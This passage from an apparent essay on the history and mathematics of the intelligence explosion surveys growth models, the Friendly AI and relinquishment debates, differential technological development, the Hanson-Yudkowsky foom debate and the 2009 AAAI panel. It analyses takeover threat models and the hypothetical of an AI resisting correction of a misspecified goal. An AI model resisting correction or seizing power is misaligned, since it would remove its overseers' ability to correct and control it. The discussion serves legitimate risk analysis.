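| 10 | 2.3 | 2.7 | no finite value |

With *r* = 1, the growth is exponential, like compound interest. With *r* = 2, *A* takes 5 years to double, then 2.5 years, then 1.25, and so on, and these times add up to 10 years. This is Yudkowsky's series again with a slower start. On a graph, the curve climbs towards a vertical line at year 10, called a vertical asymptote.

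Any *r* above 1 produces an asymptote, but it may be far away. With the same starting values, it comes after 100 years if *r* is 1.1 and after 1,000 years if *r* is 1.01. The roboticist Hans Moravec was surprised to find that an exponent of 2 produced a singularity. He then showed in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (2003) that as the exponent falls towards 1, the singularity moves further into the future, and that it disappears only when the exponent reaches exactly 1. An infinity a thousand years away is of little practical interest, so it also matters when a model reaches one.

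*Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 1999) starts with a model in which each new piece of knowledge multiplies the speed of computers. Their speed grows exponentially if people add knowledge at a steady rate, but reaches a singularity if computers produce the knowledge at a rate proportional to their speed. Moravec admitted that this model was too optimistic, because new discoveries often make old ones obsolete instead of multiplying their effect. With weaker assumptions, he still got a singularity when computing power rose with the square of knowledge, but only exponential growth when the two rose in proportion.

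Hal Finney, who had posted similar mathematics himself, thought knowledge was unlikely to keep growing in proportion to computing power, because returns diminish and large numbers of computers and people are hard to coordinate. *Re: Hans Moravec*, a 1999 message to the Extropians' list, quotes his objection. Its sender added that such equations tried to "reinvent fifty years of economic research". The criticism was fair, and economists have since supplied many of the models.

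Kurzweil (2001), in *the Law of Accelerating Returns*, used a loop much like Moravec's weakest one. Computer power rises in proportion to knowledge, and knowledge grows in proportion to computer power, which gives ordinary exponential growth. But Kurzweil's data on 49 calculators and computers showed the growth getting faster. Speed per dollar had doubled every three years before 1950 and was doubling every year by 2001. To explain this he added spending on computers, which he assumed would grow exponentially too. The result is double exponential growth, in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially. (The last formula he derives has the square of time in its exponent, which is slower than that.)

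The acceleration in Kurzweil's model therefore comes from rising spending, which he assumed, and not from machines designing better machines. The model also has no asymptote. Kurzweil, who popularized the Singularity, wrote that growth rates "remain finite, albeit extraordinarily large", so he did not expect a singularity in the mathematical sense.

### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

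In the equation with *A*^*r*, any growth faster than exponential reaches infinity at a definite date. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) argues that this is a peculiarity of the equation. He considers the case where d*A*/d*t* equals *A* × log *A*, in which *A* grows faster than any exponential but is finite at every date. Moravec found nearly the same case in 2003, and Ord reports that Kurzweil preferred it that year because it has no vertical asymptote.

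Ord gives an example of how such growth could arise. Suppose there are *A* AI researchers who share their results, and each one's productivity is proportional to the logarithm of *A*. The natural logarithm of a thousand is about 7 and that of a million is about 14, so each researcher in a group of a million would be only twice as productive as one in a group of a thousand. Growth would then accelerate forever without ever becoming infinite.

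In this kind of equation, the middle ground is narrow, and a small change in the assumptions moves growth out of it. The middle ground becomes much wider when Ord drops the assumption that improvement is continuous. A better AI system doesn't contribute to research until somebody has built it. The generation time, which is the time needed to go once around the self-improvement loop, is months or years in some loops.

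If *r* = 2, *k* = 1 and *A* starts at 1, the continuous equation makes *A* infinite after one unit of time. If *A* instead changes only at the end of each cycle, when *A*² is added to it, it goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then more than 3 million. Each value is finite, and a fixed generation time allows only a limited number of cycles before any given date, so *A* never becomes infinite, however much each cycle adds.

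Growth can reach infinity in a finite time only if generation times approach zero quickly enough. Cycles of 1 year, ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on add up to 2 years, so infinitely many fit within that time. Cycles of 1 year, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on also shrink towards zero, but their total has no limit. If infinitely many cycles do fit, even adding 1 to *A* in each would make it infinite, so the result depends almost entirely on how the cycles shrink rather than on the size of each improvement.

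Ord thinks generation times are very unlikely to approach zero. A system can rewrite the software tools around it in seconds, but it would probably soon run out of useful changes unless someone also improved the model itself. Training a better model takes months, and inventing a successor to the machines that print chips takes decades. AI might greatly shorten each of these loops and still leave some minimum time.

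Suppose speed in Yudkowsky's series still doubles in every cycle, but no cycle can be shorter than one month. The first five cycles last 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months. The sixth would last about three weeks without the minimum, but it and every later cycle take one month. The last column shows the same calculation with a minimum of three months.

| Time since machines took over | No minimum | Minimum of one month | Minimum of three months |
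|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 2 times as fast | 2 times as fast | 2 times as fast |
| 3 years | 4 times | 4 times | 4 times |
| 3½ years | 8 times | 8 times | 8 times |
| 4 years | no finite value | 64 times | 32 times |
| 5 years | – | 262,144 times | 512 times |

With a minimum doubling time, growth no longer becomes infinite, but the first three and a half years are unchanged. After that, growth becomes exponential, doubling every month, 24 times as fast as the original rate. Raising the minimum from one month to three reduces the result by a factor of 512 in the fifth year, but makes no difference during the period in which people would have to prepare.

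Ord broadly expects growth in a real explosion to begin at the exponential pace of human research, accelerate as AI shortens the cycles, settle at a faster exponential pace, and eventually level off at some limit. That limit could be well below the best intelligence physics allows, since a system might run out of training data or reach the most its type of algorithm can do.

### Estimates of the returns

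Whether growth accelerates depends on the returns to AI research, which economists and AI researchers have recently tried to estimate. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask how much a 1 percent improvement in algorithms speeds up the discovery of further improvements. If the answer is more than 1 percent, progress can accelerate without more people or chips, but if it is less, progress fades.

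Better algorithms affect later research in two ways. They leave fewer easy discoveries, which usually makes the work harder. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson among those that found AI software falls short of the threshold when only this effect is counted. Better algorithms also produce more capable AI, which can do more of the research. Ord describes a 2026 model by Davidson and colleagues in which AI already does research as well as people do. In that model, doubling the AI's efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers that the same chips can run. Adding this effect could raise the exponent from, say, 0.4 to 1.1, turning a process that fades into one that accelerates.

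The most direct estimates come from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who studied the historical record of three subfields of AI research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports Ho and Whitfill's central figures for the "returns to research effort" as between 1.2 and 1.9. This is a different quantity from the exponent in Ord's equation, although 1 is the dividing line for both. In terms of the earlier table, each doubling of efficiency takes roughly 1.4 to 1.8 times as much work as the last. Because this is less than twice as much, the doublings would come faster and faster. Chan and colleagues calculate that progress would be ten times as fast within about 18 months if AI took over all of the research, the returns stayed this high and nothing else slowed progress.

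Each of those conditions is uncertain. Testing a new algorithm takes computing power, and Chan and colleagues write that the limited data seem to rule out an explosion driven by software alone if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Nobody knows whether they must, because small experiments may reveal little about what works at full scale, but researchers have already learned to extrapolate from some very small ones. Training runs can also take three months or more, which is the kind of minimum generation time that Ord describes. Developers can partly avoid this delay by repeatedly improving the same model after its initial training, though it is unclear how much improvement that would allow.

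Cunningham and colleagues ask instead whether the loop is already strong enough to sustain an acceleration while people still do much of the work. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. By their estimate, each additional point on the index would have to raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15 percent. Since coding agents arrived, each point has raised it by about 9 percent, a figure they think has been rising. They call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation. It doesn't conflict with Ho and Whitfill's result, which is about what would happen once AI did all the research.

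Even good measurements might not show whether growth will run away. Ord points out that returns over a limited period can't show whether growth will continue to infinity, because they may rise or fall later. The result can also depend on the scale used. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo ratings, the standard scores for players, but exponentially in their odds of beating a fixed opponent. Cunningham and colleagues note that AI could become much better at the narrow tasks of AI research without improving as much at the other things people do.

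### Ten years of progress in one

The early writers' warning about speed doesn't depend on the infinities in their models, which made the models easy to dismiss because nothing in the physical world becomes infinite. Solomonoff's model reaches a hundredfold acceleration, with a century of inventions in a single year, while everything in it is still finite.

Ord gives a more modest example, in which AI makes research ten times as fast but the growth curve otherwise keeps its shape, with no explosion. Each year would then bring ten years of progress. A legislature that needs two years to pass a law would be regulating systems twenty years more advanced than those it first discussed. Safety researchers would have a tenth of the time to study each generation of systems, unless AI sped up their work equally. Chan and colleagues doubt that every kind of protection would keep pace. AI might speed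 up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while somebody has to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each person.

The same acceleration would make competition more dangerous. If a laboratory stayed six months behind its rival while both worked ten times as fast as they do now, the gap would equal five years of progress at today's pace. The leader could gain a decisive advantage, and those behind would have more reason to cut corners.

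Ord suggests that governments could require the leading laboratories to report their generation times. He also lists, as a possible restriction, a limit on how much capability may rise each month. Both measures would apply to an ordinary tenfold acceleration as well as to an explosion, so governments could adopt them without first settling which equation is right.

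## From hastening the Singularity to preparing for it, 1996 to 2006

In the 1990s, many of the people who most expected runaway progress wanted it to come sooner, partly for safety reasons. Over the next decade, a few of them came to fear reaching the Singularity unprepared, including the founder of the Singularity Institute, which had set out to build the machine that would bring it about.

### The case for speed

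In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec argued for hurrying to build intelligent machines. He granted that they threaten human existence, because even machines no cleverer than people would have enormous advantages in any competition, but he thought "we have very little choice, if our culture is to remain viable". He argued that sooner or later an unstoppable virus will evolve, an asteroid will strike or the sun will expand. A bigger and more competent culture can deal with more of these dangers, and the largest are the rarest, so he concluded that a culture growing fast enough has some chance of surviving forever.

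That sounds impossible, but the arithmetic supports it. A culture that runs a constant 10 percent risk of destruction every century has a 35 percent chance of lasting ten centuries, a 0.5 percent chance of lasting fifty, and no chance of lasting forever. If growth halves the risk each century, the chance of surviving every century is:

0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 × 0.9875 × … ≈ 0.81

This argument supports growing over centuries but gives little reason to hurry by a few decades. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) estimates that an asteroid at least a kilometre across hits the Earth about once in 500,000 years. Postponing intelligent machines by fifty years would therefore add about one chance in 10,000 of such an impact, and killing everyone would probably take a larger asteroid. Moravec also wrote of the survival of a culture, which need not include people. In a 1999 book he expected robots to succeed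 humans, much as mammals from North America had displaced South America's marsupials. Robot industries would bid up the price of matter, energy and space until people could not afford to live, though taxes on the robots might support people for a long while.

The Extropians worried about nanotechnology, a danger that might arrive much sooner than an asteroid. They took their name from "extropy", coined as the opposite of entropy, and from 1991 they had an institute and a mailing list, where they also discussed AI, extending life, and freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them. In the 1980s the engineer Eric Drexler had described nanotechnology as machines that would build things atom by atom and could copy themselves. Such machines might cure most diseases, but Drexler warned that runaway copies could reduce all life on Earth to dust within days. Anyone who expected such machines within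 a couple of decades had a reason to want superintelligence first, to help design defences.

Many Extropians also hoped that superintelligence would end ageing. About 55 million people died in 2002, or 150,000 a day, so on this view each year of delay meant more deaths than most wars cause. This is the best moral argument for speed, but it justifies less haste than it seems to. The world then had about 6 billion people, so a 1 percent risk of killing them all means an expected loss of 60 million lives. A year's delay would therefore be justified if it cut the risk of extinction by about one percentage point, even for someone who gives no weight to future generations.

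Yudkowsky, born in 1979, joined the list as a teenager. In *Raised in Technophilia*, a later post, he recalled his father saying that the present system would have outlawed the car to protect the saddle industry. At nine he read a book by Jerry Pournelle that argued against predictions of famine and against people who wanted to regulate nuclear power out of existence. He grew up seeing the defenders of technology as the good guys. After reading Vinge he decided to spend his life on the Singularity, and in his 1996 essay he tried to show how near it was.

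Yudkowsky has since written that in those years he expected any superintelligence to automatically do what was right. On that view, the fastest route to superintelligence was also the safest. By 2000 he had written a long plan for a "seed AI", a program designed to improve itself.

### Joy's proposal to stop

Bill Joy was a founder and the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, so he was hard to dismiss as an enemy of technology. In 1998 he met Kurzweil in a hotel bar, and Kurzweil gave him part of the manuscript of *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. One passage described how people might let machines make more and more decisions until switching them off "would amount to suicide". Joy found on the next page that its author was Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people. He thought Kaczynski was criminally insane but could not dismiss the reasoning,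 which resembles what Butler wrote about steam power in *Erewhon*.

In his *Wired* essay *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) argued that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics pose a danger that earlier weapons did not, because their products can copy themselves. Building a nuclear bomb took rare materials and large installations, but the new technologies might need only knowledge, which would put mass destruction within reach of small groups. Joy expected computers by 2030 to be a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000, enough for the robots that Moravec and Kurzweil predicted. He had learned from a career of trying to make software reliable that people overestimate their ability to design things.

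Joy considered escaping into space and building defensive shields, and rejected both. He saw only one realistic choice, "relinquishment", which meant not developing the most dangerous technologies and "limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". His model was the American decision to give up biological weapons without waiting for other countries to do the same. The government had reasoned that such weapons were hard to invent but easy to copy, so inventing them would only arm its enemies. Treaties banning biological and chemical weapons followed in 1972 and 1993. For the new technologies, Joy wanted inspections on an unprecedented scale, an oath for scientists like the one doctors take, and whistleblowers to report violations.

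The precedent is weaker than Joy made it sound. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty and then ran a huge secret weapons programme, which Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992. The treaty has no inspection system that might have caught it. The American reasoning still holds when a rival cheats, because a country can be safer if it doesn't invent something that others would copy. But it is harder to apply to AI, because the United States gave up a weapon it had little use for, whereas a country that gave up AI would lose medicines, profits and perhaps military strength. Joy saw this difficulty, and wrote that the new technologies do not divide neatly into civilian and military uses and that an arms race over them was perhaps the greatest risk.

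### Gradual change and the market

Before writing the essay, Joy flew to Los Angeles to discuss his worries with Danny Hillis, who had co-founded a supercomputer company. Hillis told him that the changes would come gradually and that people would get used to them.

Kurzweil made a fuller case of this kind. He was an optimist in that he thought the risk worth taking, but he did not think the future was safe. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* an imaginary reader asks whether we are risking the survival of the human race for the sake of this opportunity, and Kurzweil answers, "Yeah, basically." Joy quoted him as giving humanity a "better than even" chance of surviving.

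In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil argued that an open market offers the best protection. If technology advances in small steps and customers have to accept each one, the resulting machines should reflect what people value. He was willing to give up narrow categories of technology, such as tiny replicators able to survive in the wild. But he thought a broad ban would require a totalitarian government and would drive the work underground, where irresponsible people would do it.

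Customers are good at rejecting a product that harms them soon after they buy it, but bad at rejecting one that harms somebody else or works well for years before it fails. This problem gets worse at the pace Kurzweil himself forecast, because small steps give people time to react only if they come slowly. Burden and colleagues cite his prediction that the twenty-first century would bring 20,000 years of progress, an average of 200 years of progress per calendar year. At that rate, if a defect took five years to show, the industry would already have advanced by the equivalent of a thousand years.

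Other critics attacked relinquishment directly. *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), which appeared on the Extropians' website a month after Joy's essay, called his ideas about it unrealistic and accused him of ignoring people who had studied these questions for years. Joy could have been right without reading their work, but the charge that relinquishment could not work is serious. The following year Yudkowsky, who by then had his own organisation, set out the reasons in more detail.

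### An institute to build the machine

In May 2000, at a gathering of Drexler's Foresight Institute, Yudkowsky talked with Brian Atkins and Sabine Stoeckel about starting an organisation. In July they founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Its purpose was to build a safe, advanced AI because of the enormous good it could do. Yudkowsky sent a draft of his theory to people he knew from the mailing lists and asked for comments before its official launch in June 2001.

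In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) used "Friendly AI" to mean an AI that benefits people and does not harm them, however intelligent it becomes. He argued that people resent their masters and look after themselves first because evolution built them that way, and that nobody has to build an AI with those traits. When asked whether AIs would put their own goals before humanity's, he asked where such goals would come from. He expected any disaster to come from a mistake rather than from the kind of robot rebellion seen in fiction.

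Yudkowsky thought programmers would almost certainly make mistakes, so a list of rules would not be enough and the AI had to be able to recover from their errors. If they described a goal badly and the AI took their words as its final aim, it would have a reason to resist a later correction, because a corrected AI would no longer pursue that aim. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to treat the words as evidence about what the programmers were trying to describe, so that it would accept a correction as further evidence. He wrote that "if the AI stops wanting to be Friendly, you've already lost," since this approach would work only if the AI wanted to get the answer right in the first place.

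Yudkowsky asked designers of AI to plan as engineers do. A cautious accountant assumes that a toll bridge will get half the expected traffic, but a cautious engineer assumes it will get ten times the expected traffic, most of it heavy trucks. Designers of AI, he argued, should likewise assume that their machine will reach superintelligence within weeks or hours, that it will not need human cooperation, and that they must avoid any irreversible error. He also thought this kind of takeoff was the most likely.

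By 2001 he accepted that a machine would not develop good aims on its own, but he was still in a hurry. He argued that as computers improve, building an AI gets easier, until a good programmer can do it alone or somebody does it by accident. Making it friendly requires understanding, which faster chips do not provide, so every year of waiting helps careless builders more than careful ones. He even saw no good reason why a friendly AI should not become superintelligent as fast as it could, because he thought power corrupts only creatures that evolved to abuse it.

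This strategy depended on Yudkowsky's estimate that friendliness would take at most a tenth as much programming work as the rest of the AI. If a careless team needed ten years, a careful team of the same size would then need at most eleven, and a little more talent or money could make up the difference. If friendliness took as much work as everything else combined, the careful team would need twenty years and finish a decade behind. Yudkowsky gave no evidence for the figure beyond his own theory, and nobody had built either part of such an AI.

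He replied to Joy that saying "we" must give up a technology assumes "a degree of social unity that humanity simply does not possess". He suggested that anyone who thought otherwise should start by getting every country to give up nuclear weapons, which have almost no civilian use. Like Vinge, he thought that a ban would only let someone else develop the technology first. He added that whoever did so would probably know less about making AI safe, because a ban would also stop researchers from openly sharing what they learned about safety.

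Yudkowsky thought people support such bans because they can't bear to accept any risk. Faced with a 20 percent risk of catastrophe, they may prefer a plan with a 5 percent chance of eliminating the risk and a 95 percent chance of raising it to 90 percent. But that plan leads to catastrophe 85.5 percent of the time (0.95 × 0.90). On his figures, a ban would be worth trying only if it had a better than 78 percent chance of working. That threshold depends heavily on how much harm a failed ban does. If failure raised the risk to only 30 percent, a ban with better than a one in three chance of working would be worth trying. Yudkowsky offered the figures as an illustration and did not show that a failed ban would be nearly as harmful as they imply.

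He opposed regulation too. He thought a committee would choose whatever sounded safest, probably unbreakable laws like Asimov's, and that no court could check whether a program had the right aims. He preferred to leave the matter to the leading researchers, assuming that the cleverest would run the most advanced projects and also understand the danger best. But his own plans of a few years earlier had shown that cleverness doesn't guarantee caution. Instead of regulation, he proposed "selective support", which meant choosing the technology that should come first and supporting its development.

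### Changing the order of inventions

Bostrom, who had joined the Extropians' list in 1995 and was now a philosopher at Yale, reached a similar proposal from a more general argument. He presented a version of *Existential Risks* at a Foresight Institute meeting in April 2001, and thanked Joy among the people who had discussed it with him. He sorted risks by how many people they affect and by whether the victims can recover, and existential risks are the worst on both counts. He complained that scholars had written less about them than about the habits of the dung fly. People usually learn to handle a danger by suffering it and doing better next time, but they can't learn that way from an existential catastrophe because they wouldn't recover from the first one.

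In his subjective opinion, it would be misguided to put the chance of an existential disaster below 25 percent. He roughly ranked the ways humanity might suddenly die out and put a badly programmed superintelligence fourth, after the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war, and somebody turning off a computer simulation that we might be living in. His example was a machine that is told to solve a mathematical problem and turns the solar system into a calculator, killing the person who asked.

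Bostrom's definition also covers the permanent loss of humanity's potential, so he counted a world that stopped developing for good as an existential disaster. On that definition, giving up advanced technology forever can't be the safe choice. Joy could fairly have answered that a peaceful civilisation with modest technology is no disaster, and that Bostrom had built his own hopes for the future into the definition.

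Bostrom's practical argument does not depend on the definition. In his view, if a technology is feasible and profitable, somebody will probably develop it, especially if it needs no rare materials or large factories. But people can affect how soon each technology arrives, and so which comes first. He therefore proposed slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, above all those that protect against the dangerous ones. He called this policy differential technological development.

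One of his cases shows how much the order matters. In 2001 Australian scientists trying to make a contraceptive virus to control mice accidentally made a mousepox virus that killed every unvaccinated mouse and half of the vaccinated ones. Their method soon appeared in a scientific journal, and scientists suspected that a similar change would make human smallpox deadlier. Suppose that once such a method is public, there is a 1 percent chance each year that someone uses it against people, until there is a vaccine that works against the altered virus. If the method comes out ten years before the vaccine, the total risk is nearly 10 percent. If funders prioritize the vaccine and the scientists hold back their method, cutting the gap to two years, the risk is about 2 percent, even though the world ends up with the same two inventions.

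This policy requires less cooperation than a ban does. A single foundation can pay for a vaccine without anyone's permission, and the vaccine is just as useful if some countries refuse to cooperate. Bostrom acknowledged that slowing a technology down still takes cooperation. He thought that if dangerous nanotechnology were about to spread and some country refused all regulation, other countries would have to be ready to use force.

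Bostrom wanted superintelligence to come before nanotechnology, because a superintelligence could help design defences against destructive replicators, while nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer. He added that we will have to face the dangers of superintelligence "at some point no matter what". This is true, but the size of the danger may change. Suppose that a superintelligence built today would carry a 20 percent risk of catastrophe, and that nanotechnology carries a 2 percent risk each year until defences exist. Suppose also that people would need ten years to build these defences, but a superintelligence would need only one.

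| Order | Risk from superintelligence | Risk from nanotechnology | Combined risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence first | 20% | 2% | 22% |
| Nanotechnology first, AI no safer after ten years | 20% | 18% | 35% |
| Nanotechnology first, AI safer after ten years | 5% | 18% | 22% |
| Nanotechnology first, AI much safer after ten years | 1% | 18% | 19% |

Bostrom's order is clearly better if ten more years would not make AI safer. If researchers could use the time to cut the risk from 20 percent to 5, the two orders are about equal, and if they could cut it further, waiting is better. The case for hurrying therefore depends on how much preparation would help, as well as on how soon nanotechnology would arrive. Joy had thought the breakthrough to Drexler's machines quite likely within twenty years, but nobody made it in that time, so people who wanted superintelligence early as a protection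 against nanotechnology had overestimated the danger.

The astronomer Martin Rees took human extinction seriously but did not expect a Singularity. In his 2003 book *Our Final Century*, he gave civilisation no better than even odds of surviving the century. According to Burden and colleagues, he also placed Vinge and Kurzweil at or beyond "the visionary fringe" and compared belief in the Singularity to the Rapture, when some Christians expect to rise to heaven. The comparison fits some of the enthusiasts, who hoped to escape death within their own lifetimes. It is a reason to be suspicious of the dates they predicted, since people who badly want something tend to expect it soon. It has less force against the warning, because the people who gave it expected to be harmed if they were right. Burden and colleagues consider Rees's doubts reasonable for the time, when the whole subject was still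 speculative.

### From building to preparing

*Yudkowsky's Coming of Age*, an index by Yudkowsky and Ruby to the posts in which Yudkowsky later told his story, dates his change of mind to roughly 2000 to 2003, with the last step in 2003. By his own account, it began as a precaution. He still thought a superintelligence would discover what was right, but he admitted that there might be no such truth to discover, so he started to work out how to give a machine good aims in that case. Through this work he gradually gave up his original belief and concluded that intelligence does not supply good aims by itself, and that a machine built without them would be fatal even if its makers meant well. In "The Magnitude of His Own Folly" he described realizing that his early plans might have destroyed the world if he had been able to carry them out.

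He wrote this in 2008, when he had a lesson to draw from it, and people tend to tidy up the story of how they changed their minds. His writing from 2001 fits this account, but suggests that he changed his mind about two things at different times. By 2001 he already believed that a machine's aims need deliberate work, but not yet that the work was hard enough to be a reason for slowing down.

Yudkowsky's aims for a friendly AI were still unsettled. In 2001 he had mostly wanted it to respect each person's choices. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that it should do what humanity would wish if people knew more and thought faster, wherever those wishes agreed. Burden and colleagues point out that he didn't settle how much agreement this would take. He joked that the text would stay current until late June, when he planned to have an unexpected insight, and then added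 that the insight had taken two days. He now regards most of what he wrote before 2002 as obsolete.

The change in the institute is harder to date. Burden and colleagues write that it moved from trying to create advanced AI to working on its dangers, but that it is not clear exactly when. Some evidence suggests it had done so by the middle of the decade. In 2001 Yudkowsky had wanted to spread his ideas as widely as possible. But from 2005 to 2007 he and a few colleagues worked on the mathematics of machines that reason about themselves and published almost none of it, partly because they did not want to speed up AI without equal progress on safety.

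In February 2006 Peter Thiel, a founder of PayPal, gave the institute $100,000. Later that year it held the first Singularity Summit, an annual conference where technologists and investors interested in the future also heard about the risks of AI.

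## The dispute over whether intelligence would explode, 2008 to 2016

Much of the case for preparing early depends on takeoff being fast. In 1998 Hanson tried to get Vinge to defend the idea of such a fast takeoff, but gave up. Ten years later he tried again with Yudkowsky, who by then shared a blog with him, and got a much longer answer. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their posts, most of them from November and December 2008. "Foom" was their slang for a sudden explosion.

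### One project or a whole economy

Hanson and Yudkowsky both thought that human-level machines would more likely than not appear within a century, and that somebody should already be working out how to make them friendly. They disagreed about whether a single AI, written by programmers, would go suddenly and without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put the chance below 1 percent and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10 percent. Yudkowsky used "fast" to mean weeks or hours, although he said his argument would still matter if the process took two years. Hanson thought the first human-level machines would probably be emulations, which are detailed copies of human brains running on computers.

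Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool, which has found a set of tools that are good for improving one another. It plans to keep improving them in private until it can enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would persuade an investor to believe this, then described the nearest real case he knew. In 1962 the engineer Douglas Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. By 1968 the team could show a thousand computer professionals a mouse, hypertext, email and video conferencing. Engelbart had seen further ahead than almost anyone, yet he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team broke up. Hanson concluded that, besides a few great insights, tools need thousands of small ones, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

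The comparison astonished Yudkowsky. Engelbart's tools helped people write and communicate without changing their brains, but an AI able to rewrite its own methods of thinking would improve the thing making the improvements. He compared this to reinvesting the interest on a bond. A bond that pays $10 a year yields $30 in three years if its owner spends the money, but the payments grow if the owner buys more bonds. Yudkowsky thought nearly all progress so far had been like spending the interest. Evolution produced cleverer animals with little change in how evolution works, and scientists produced better science with the same kind of brain that the first farmers had.

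The contrast is less sharp than he made it. Engelbart's team did use its tools to make better tools, and the gains were small. An AI that rewrote itself would have a more direct feedback loop, but we can't tell from that alone how strong the loop would be.

Hanson preferred to judge by earlier jumps in economic growth. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012) quotes his figures for how long the world economy took to double. The last row gives the guess Hanson defended in the debate.

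| Period | Time for the economy to double | Speed-up over the period before |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting and gathering | 250,000 years | – |
| Farming | 900 years | about 280 times |
| Industry | 15 years | 60 times |
| Next | a week to a month | about 180 to 780 times |

Hanson accepted that the economy could come to double every month, which would make it 4,096 times as large after a year, but he doubted that one project could keep such growth to itself. Early humans kept the whole advantage of useful changes in their brains because they did not exchange genes with chimpanzees. Farmers and factory owners could not keep their methods to themselves, because other people copied them. Hanson argued that each transition had therefore spread its gains more equally than the last, and he expected AI companies to copy one another, trade and share standards too. Three transitions are weak evidence for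 a law of history, and Hanson himself gave a probability of between a quarter and a half that the pattern of growth would not continue.

Yudkowsky's best historical case was the difference between chimpanzees and humans. A human brain is only about three times as large as expected for a primate of our size, and evolution produced the change in a few million years. Yet chimpanzees can't take part in a human economy, and four of them together can't do what one person does. He added that the later steps in human evolution had not taken ten times as long as the earlier ones. He took this as evidence that natural selection had not met diminishing returns on the way to human intelligence, and he saw no reason for them to begin at the human level.

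Modest changes to a brain can evidently have enormous effects, but that doesn't mean anyone can find such changes quickly. Yudkowsky thought people waste so much effort on red herrings and silly ideas that correcting the visible flaws in human thinking would speed up the mental part of science at least a thousandfold. Hanson answered that he could tell a car's bumper was too heavy without having any idea how to make a car.

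Much of the disagreement was about whether a mind's abilities depend more on its architecture (its basic design) or its content (what it knows). Rivals can share content and build it up together, whereas a new architecture might put one project far ahead. Lenat had concluded from his program Eurisko that AIs learn slowly because they know so little, and he had started Cyc, a huge collection of common-sense knowledge coded by hand. Hanson found this plausible. Yudkowsky thought no amount of computing power could make Cyc dangerous, because it stored sentences about the world without understanding them.

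Hanson then made a rough calculation that twenty insights, each doubling an AI's power, would multiply it about a million times, which he thought was nowhere near enough to take over the world. To match billions of people, a machine that began at the level of one person would need about 33 doublings. Yudkowsky did not think it had to match everyone. He estimated that an AI which had reached the critical point in its self-improvement would need to become between a hundred and a million times better to invent advanced nanotechnology, and that further gains would follow. By that estimate, Hanson's twenty insights would have been enough. They therefore disagreed about how much power a takeover requires, as well as how many great insights there were to find.

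In 2010 Hanson also compared minds to cities. The land around New York is worth trillions of dollars because of how the city is organised, yet nobody expects a genius to discover a theory of cities and design one so good that everybody moves there. Cities work because people have got many interdependent details right, and Hanson thought minds also depended on many such details. The comparison suits the complexity of minds, but a programmer, unlike a city planner, can copy an AI, change one part and test the result by the next morning.

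Hanson also objected to Yudkowsky's way of reasoning. He thought people should predict remote events with concepts that have already proved useful on familiar problems, such as economists' growth models. Yudkowsky asked how anybody could have predicted the rise of humans using only concepts tested before humans existed. Hanson conceded that some observers might have lacked enough evidence to do so. His rule sensibly guards against speculation, but it works badly for the first event of a new kind, and the two disagreed about whether AI would be one.

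Even if no single project pulled ahead, people could still lose control. Yudkowsky pointed out that it is much easier to argue that AIs won't outrun one another than that they won't outrun humans as a group. Hanson replied that the AIs would need laws and property rights to keep the peace among themselves, and could not easily exterminate humans without endangering those institutions. That is some comfort, but human survival would then depend on laws that people might no longer be able to enforce.

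In a guest post, James Miller worried about what governments would do before then. He imagined the American and Chinese militaries each wishing that both would slow down for safety, yet each taking huge chances to win. Hanson answered that there need not be a race.

### The AAAI panel

Leading AI researchers had mostly stayed out of these arguments. In 2008 Eric Horvitz, the president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), set up a panel to look into them. AAAI asked the panel to separate "the myths and potential realities" in people's anxieties about the long-term future of AI. It also asked the panel to consider whether researchers needed guidelines and whether policies should constrain the behaviour of autonomous systems.

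AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 participants, chaired by Horvitz and Bart Selman of Cornell University. They included Margaret Boden, Tom Mitchell, Andrew Ng and Sebastian Thrun, but none of the writers who had argued for an intelligence explosion. After months of email and telephone calls, nineteen of the members met on 21 and 22 February 2009 at Asilomar in California. Molecular biologists had met there in 1975, during a moratorium on research that combined DNA from different organisms. In *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, Horvitz and Selman (2009) wrote that they chose the place partly for this association, but they stressed that the biologists had faced an urgent problem, whereas AI researchers openly called progress in their own field "somewhat disappointing".

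One of the panel's three groups considered the pace of AI and the loss of control. It reviewed earlier writing on an intelligence explosion and was sceptical overall about an explosion, a coming Singularity and any large-scale loss of control. It suggested telling the public that such outcomes were unlikely and explaining why scientists were comfortable. It still recommended research on understanding and verifying the range of behaviours of complex systems, to reduce unexpected outcomes. Some members also wanted researchers to define "intelligence explosion" better and distinguish its different kinds.

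These recommendations are somewhat at odds, because if the term still needed a definition, the panel was in a poor position to reassure people about it. The interim report gives almost no reasons for the reassurance apart from the slow pace of the field. That pace was a fair reason to expect no explosion soon, but much weaker evidence about what would happen once machines could do AI research.

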